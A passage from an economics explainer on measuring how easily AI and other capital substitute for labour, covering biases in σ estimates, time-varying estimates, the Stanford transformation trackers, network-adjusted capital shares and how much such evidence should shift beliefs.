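AI capital's income ÷ labour's income = (recorded income of AI capital + cloud payments for AI) ÷ wages

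Leaving out cloud payments makes the estimate of σ too low. Suppose firms spend 5 on software for every 100 they spend on wages, and the true σ is 1.5. If software becomes half as expensive relative to wages, spending on it should rise to about 7.1 per 100 of wages. If 3 of that now goes to cloud providers and is left out, recorded spending falls from 5 to 4.1. An economist would then estimate σ at about 0.7 and conclude that software and labour are complements.

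The accounts credit industries that sell cloud services with income from capital that their customers use, so the error there runs the other way. Across the whole economy the two errors roughly cancel, unless the providers earn monopoly profits, which make capital's total share look too high. But Bontadini and colleagues exclude the information and communication industry, where the error raises σ, and keep the industries where it lowers σ. The effect on their results is probably modest, because cloud services were a small part of most firms' costs for much of 1998 to 2019. For American firms outside the software industry, adding estimated cloud payments, which include ordinary computing as well as AI, noticeably raises the share of income that goes to digital capital.

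Under the 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts, some long-term contracts for dedicated cloud hardware will count as the customer's capital, but pay-per-use access, which is how most firms buy AI, will not.

### Prices that leave out quality

A new model that does better work at the same price per word makes AI cheaper, but a price index that isn't adjusted for quality won't show this. Bontadini and colleagues built a trial index from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026, excluding two unusual ones from the trend. The price of processing text fell by about 24.5% a year. When they divided each price by the model's score on a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, the estimated fall was 38.5% a year, with a margin of error from 14% to 56%. Haskel (2026), one of the four economists, later summarised the fall as about 30%.

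These figures are rough because the test-score scale has no natural zero. A score of 150 therefore does not mean that a model does 50% more useful work than one that scores 100. Adding 100 points to every score would not change the ranking of models, but it would make the estimated price fall more slowly.

Only if σ is below one do missing quality improvements add to the downward bias in its estimates, as Bontadini and colleagues think they do. Suppose AI's price relative to wages falls to a quarter of its former level but the statistics record a fall to only a half. The economist then attributes the same change in income shares to a price change half as large in logarithms, so the estimate is twice as far from one as the true value. A true σ of 0.8 would be estimated as 0.6, and a true σ of 1.2 as 1.4.

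This error cannot turn a substitute into a complement, unlike the error from cloud services. Erratic mistakes in the price index have the opposite effect, pulling σ toward one as errors in the capital stock do, because statisticians calculate the quantity of software by dividing spending by its price. If the index misses the same amount of improvement every year in every country, the constants in Bontadini and colleagues' equations absorb the error and σ is unaffected.

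### A few firms, and older technology

A handful of companies make most of the world's investment in large AI models, so national figures on AI capital mostly describe those companies. A national σ estimated from these figures would be too high for other businesses, such as law firms and bakeries, if computing power replaces the AI companies' staff as easily as Whitfill and Wu's first estimate suggests. It could be too low if their second estimate is closer to the truth.

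Slow adoption elsewhere lowers σ more predictably, as slow adjustment does for other capital. Firms that have not yet tried AI do not respond to its price. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report from a US government survey that 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026.

The data also describe older technology. Caunedo and colleagues' figures end in 2015, Aum and Shin's in 2018, those of Bontadini and colleagues in 2019, Jerbashian's in 2020 and Whitfill and Wu's in 2024. A spreadsheet or database needed somebody to operate it, so a firm gained little from buying more than its staff could use. An AI agent that prepares accounts by itself does not have that limit. Estimates from the earlier period are therefore probably too low for tasks that agents can do alone, but they may still be a fair guide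 to the whole economy if people remain essential to other tasks.

Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also change how firms combine tasks, which might push their elasticities above one. They give Amazon as an example. Online retail replaced much of the work of running a shop with software and warehouses, and the spending records of existing shops would have given little sign that this was possible.

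## Whether the elasticity is rising, and what a rise would show

Most estimates give a single value of σ for several decades of data, so they cannot show whether labour has become easier to replace. A few economists let σ change over time, but they disagree about whether it is rising or falling. With each of their methods, other changes in the economy can look like a change in σ.

### Estimates that let σ change

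Growiec and Mućk (2015), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, studied American business outside housing from 1948 to 2013. In one version of their model, σ depends on how much capital the economy has:

σ = σ₀ × (k/k₀)^ψ

Here k is capital per unit of effective labour, which counts workers' growing efficiency as if it were extra workers, and k₀ is its average over the period. σ₀ is the value of σ at that average, and ψ (psi) measures how strongly σ responds to k. If ψ is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary CES function. They estimate the equations for output and both income shares together and put σ₀ at 0.79 and ψ at 0.64. A 10% fall in k from its average would lower σ to about 0.74.

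Their estimate of σ stayed at about 0.8 to 0.9 from 1948 until the 1980s, then began a long decline. They tried four formulas, in which σ depends on income shares, relative prices, k or the capital-output ratio, and in most of them σ fell to about 0.7. When they estimated the model in two steps instead, the averages for the years after 2000 were between 0.48 and 0.63.

In the model, σ can change only when k does, and k fell because investment did not keep up with the growth in workers' efficiency, about 1.8% a year. The fall in σ therefore does not mean that American machines became worse at replacing people.

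Automation could also make σ appear to fall in this model. Suppose k is 20% below its average, and capital normally receives a third of income. With σ at 0.8, capital's share would be 34.6%. If automation raises the share to 38.5%, a model without automation would fit that share only if σ were 0.5. In the task economy used earlier, ignoring automation raised the estimate of σ instead, because capital per worker was rising.

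The decline also depends on what Growiec and Mućk assumed about technology. When they let the efficiency of capital change too, σ still drifted down, but the turning point in the 1980s disappeared, and ψ was no longer distinguishable from zero when they estimated the equations together. They left out mark-ups, which could also affect the result.

In the published version of the European study, Jerbashian found that the overall σ rose but stayed below one. In the model, digital and traditional capital each have their own constant σ, so the overall figure can change only if the mix of capital changes.

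The figures in the December 2024 draft suggest that this effect is small. Digital capital's share of capital income rose from 15% in 1996 to 18% in 2020. Under the draft's estimates, and assuming that all kinds of capital grow by the same percentage, the overall σ would rise from about 0.81 to 0.82 over those 24 years. If labour's share stayed at 66%, σ would pass one only when digital capital received about three fifths of capital income.

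The draft's own calculation gave a different path, from 1.37 in 1996 to 1.39 in 2008 and back to 1.37 in 2020. When Jerbashian instead treated all capital as one input and estimated σ directly, the estimate was 0.98. When that σ could follow a curve over time, it rose and then fell in Europe, but fell and then rose in the United States. So the same database gives different levels and trends depending on the method, although the American result uses only 24 yearly observations.

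Feder lets technology change σ directly, rather than through the amount or mix of capital. Using national data for 32 OECD countries from 1994 to 2019, Feder split the effect of technology on output into neutral gains, bias, and changes in how easily capital and labour replace each other. Averaged over all countries and years, bias raised output 41% above what 1994 technology would have produced, changing substitutability added 1.3%, and neutral gains added almost nothing. Substitutability mattered most in Canada, South Korea and Britain, and its effect was growing in Australia, Japan and the United States.

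A growing effect on output is not the same as a rising σ, and Feder thinks that some economies gained because capital and labour became more complementary. The method also has a deeper problem. Feder calculates what labour's share would be if σ were one, using this expression:

(w/r) ÷ (K/L + w/r)

Feder then attributes the gap between this figure and labour's actual share to σ being different from one. But multiplying the top and bottom by rL gives wL ÷ (wL + rK), which is labour's share of all payments to labour and capital. Under Feder's assumptions of perfect competition and constant returns, those payments must add up to total output, so the expression equals labour's actual share whatever σ is. The gap must therefore come from payments that do not add up to total output.

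One likely reason is that Feder uses the rate of return on capital as r, which leaves out wear. This would put the yearly cost of the $100,000 machine in the first section at $5,000 instead of $18,000. Feder also had to drop six countries because their calculated σ was negative in some years. The results are weak evidence that σ has changed anywhere.

A 2018 comparison of OECD and other countries looked for the causes of changes in σ. In the OECD countries σ was below one, and it rose with globalisation but fell as the level of technology rose. In the other countries the results varied more, but technology seemed to make labour easier to replace.

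| Source | Place and period | Direction of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Mućk | United States, 1948–2013 | Stable, then down from the 1980s |
| Jerbashian, from separate kinds of capital | Europe, 1996–2020 | Up, in the published version |
| Jerbashian, direct estimate in the draft | Europe, 1996–2020 | Up, then down |
| Jerbashian, direct estimate in the draft | United States, 1997–2020 | Down, then up |
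| Feder | 32 OECD countries, 1994–2019 | Different in each country |

These studies mostly agree that σ is below one, but they do not agree that it is rising. Oberfield and Raval find a slight decline for American factories, which adds a little to the evidence for a fall. All the data end by 2020, so none of these results bears on AI agents.

### What can raise measured σ when machines are no better at replacing people

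Knoblach and Stöckl call the elasticity that researchers usually estimate "effective" because it depends on institutions as well as technology. Suppose a union agreement requires two operators for every machine, whatever the wage. If the agreement lapses, firms can respond to higher wages by cutting crews, and measured σ rises even though the machines are the same.

A change in the mix of industries has a similar effect. Suppose two industries of equal size use the same proportions of capital and labour, with a σ of 0.4 in one and 0.8 in the other. Their combined σ is 0.6. If the more flexible industry grows to three quarters of the total, the combined σ rises to 0.7, although neither industry has changed its methods.

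Offshoring can raise the estimate much more. A factory might have 100 workers, 40 of whom assemble parts by hand. If wages rise by 10% relative to the rental price of capital and the firm starts buying assembled parts from abroad, it keeps the same machines but has only 60 workers, so its capital-labour ratio rises by two thirds. An economist who saw only the factory's own accounts would calculate a σ of about 5, although foreign workers rather than machines replaced the 40 assemblers. This may partly explain why σ rises with globalisation in the OECD countries.

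The period over which a study measures changes matters because firms adjust slowly. In the earlier example of slow adjustment, the response was 0.54 after five years and would be 0.79 after twenty. If one study measures changes over five years and a later one over twenty, σ will seem to have risen by almost half. The state of the economy can matter too. Jerbashian cites work in which σ rises in recessions and falls in booms, so comparing a boom with a later recession could show a rise that soon disappears.

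Market power is harder to rule out. In the earlier example, a mark-up that rose from zero to 5% turned a true σ of 0.5 into an estimate of 1.2. If mark-ups were steady in one period and rose in the next, an economist who ignored them would report that σ had more than doubled and risen above one.

Automation can raise the estimated elasticity without changing σ, as it did in the task economy. Correcting the estimate perfectly would therefore also remove the sign that automation was replacing labour.

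### What can keep σ flat while machines replace people

In the task model, automation leaves σ unchanged. Even where new technology makes labour easier to replace, the change may not appear in the data until prices move. An economist studying the warehouse with the more flexible packing line could not have seen that σ had changed until wages rose.

A large change in a small part of the economy can also be hard to detect in the national figure. Suppose σ rises from 0.5 to 5 in industries that make up 2% of the economy and stays at 0.5 everywhere else. If all industries are equally capital-intensive, the national figure rises only to 0.59, an increase much smaller than the differences between existing estimates.

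There are recent signs of uneven change of this kind. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the American information sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. This does not by itself mean that machines have replaced workers, but whether or not they have, the sector's faster growth would not show up in a national average.

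Employment is changing unevenly too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes payroll records for 25,000 American firms, with 4.6 million workers in the sample in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Since then, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

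The lab also compared occupations by how people use AI. Young workers' employment fell, or grew more slowly, where users mostly handed whole tasks to AI, but it showed no clear relation to how often people worked on tasks together with AI. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing young workers, but other explanations remain. The lab cites Danish research that found similar patterns by age but no link to whether employers encouraged the use of AI, and a study that attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample, so even if AI were the whole explanation, a national σ would hardly change.

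### Tracking transformation without σ

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) follows twelve American data series every month for signs that capital is becoming able to drive growth without labour. The lab started from Nordhaus's six indicators of a singularity and kept three: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It left out σ, whose estimates are hard to maintain and interpret.

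The lab also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because automation could move it either way. The ratio might rise at first, if firms accumulated machines before automation raised output much, and would probably fall later as each machine produced more. Nordhaus's sixth indicator, productivity growth that the national accounts miss, has no regularly updated estimates.

These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

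| Series | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral |
| Growth of output per hour of work | Neutral |
| Ten-year interest rate after inflation | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share of any sector | Neutral |
| Computing and similar equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
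| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

To grade a series, the lab fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the series normally deviates from it. It then simulates many paths for later years in which the series stays around its 2010 level. The evidence is strong if the actual average over the past year is higher than at least 95% of the simulated values, mild if it is higher than 80% to 95% of them, contradictory if it is higher than 20% or fewer, and neutral otherwise.

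If nothing had changed since 2010, each series would have a one in five chance of a mild or strong grade, so we would expect two or three of the twelve to get one by luck. Six did, but several of the series measure overlapping things, so this is less surprising than it looks. The choice of 2010 also matters, because a series that has kept rising at its old pace since then will score well. The lab intended this because it treats a persistent trend as evidence. Both series with strong grades, capital's share and the share of software and research, have continued increases that began long before generative AI.

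In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker*, a small movement in an indicator can change its grade. The tracker graded the interest rate neutral in an earlier version and mild in July, although the lab's comment on it was the same both times. That one change moved the totals from seven neutral, three mild and two strong to six neutral, four mild and two strong. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in either version.

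Research at the Federal Reserve supports the neutral readings for productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has had small effects on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. It also finds small and mixed effects on the labour market and a sharp rise in data-centre investment. The researchers completed most of the analysis in June 2026, when most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, so the neutral readings describe an early stage of adoption better than they describe what the technology can do.

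### Capital's share along the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share follows each dollar that a customer spends down the whole supply chain and counts how much of it ends up with owners of capital:

network-adjusted share = firm's own capital income ÷ its revenue + sum of (fraction of revenue spent on each input × that input's network-adjusted share)

Suppose a chip maker pays out 20% of its revenue in wages, keeps 30% as capital income and spends 50% on electricity. The power company pays 10% in wages, keeps 60% as capital income and spends 30% on chips. The two shares depend on each other, so one has to solve for them together:

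chips = 0.3 + 0.5 × electricity

electricity = 0.6 + 0.3 × chips

When suppliers are included, capital receives 71% of the income from chips and 81% from electricity. Of the income each firm generates itself, capital receives 60% at the chip maker and 86% at the power company. Including suppliers raises the chip maker's figure because its supplier uses little labour, and lowers the power company's because people helped to make the chips it buys.

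If neither firm paid any wages, both shares would be 100%, and the two industries could keep expanding without workers. This is the case of robots building robots, so the measure could reveal an important change that an economy-wide σ would average away. In the July readings, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any sector was below its peak earlier in the century. Neither is a sign of such a loop in the United States. A high reading would need careful interpretation, because a chip maker that used its market power to raise prices would probably increase the share without replacing any workers.

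### How much a measured rise should change a belief

How far a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose somebody thinks there is a 30% chance that labour is becoming replaceable, or odds of 3 to 7. A study then reports that σ has risen. The chance of such a report is 60% if labour is becoming replaceable and 30% if it isn't. Because the report is twice as likely if labour is becoming replaceable, the odds double to 6 to 7, which is a probability of about 46%.

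If a second sign is also twice as likely when labour is becoming replaceable, and is independent of the first, the odds double again to 12 to 7, or 63%. But many signs are not independent. The usual estimates of σ use the division of income between labour and capital, so a rise in capital's share can lead to both a higher σ and a strong grade for the capital share. Suppose that once the study has reported a rise in σ, the capital share also gets a strong grade in 90% of cases if labour is becoming replaceable and in 80% if it isn't. The second sign then multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and the belief rises from 46% to 49%.

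| Invented evidence | Odds multiplied by | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Measured σ rises | 2 | 46% |
| σ rises, and so does an independent sign | 4 | 63% |
| σ rises, and so does a sign from the same income shares | 2.25 | 49% |
| σ rises, but other causes often produce a rise | 1.2 | 34% |
| Measured σ does not rise | 0.57 | 20% |

The fourth row shows that the belief hardly changes if offshoring, mark-ups or a change of method would produce a rise in 50%, rather than 30%, of the cases where labour is not becoming replaceable. There are many such causes, so when a new estimate differs from an old one in both method and data, a multiplier of 1.2 is probably more accurate than one of 2.

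The last row overstates how reassuring a flat σ is. If automation usually leaves σ unchanged, a rise might appear in only 35% of the cases where labour is becoming replaceable. Seeing no rise would then lower the belief only from 30% to 28%.

Payroll records are more independent evidence than another measure of capital's share, because they count jobs instead of income. A stronger test would estimate σ with the same method for the same firms before and after they adopted AI, using wage differences that AI did not cause. If a rise in that estimate were five times as likely when labour was becoming replaceable as when it was not, a rise would on its own increase the probability that labour was becoming replaceable from 30% to 68%.
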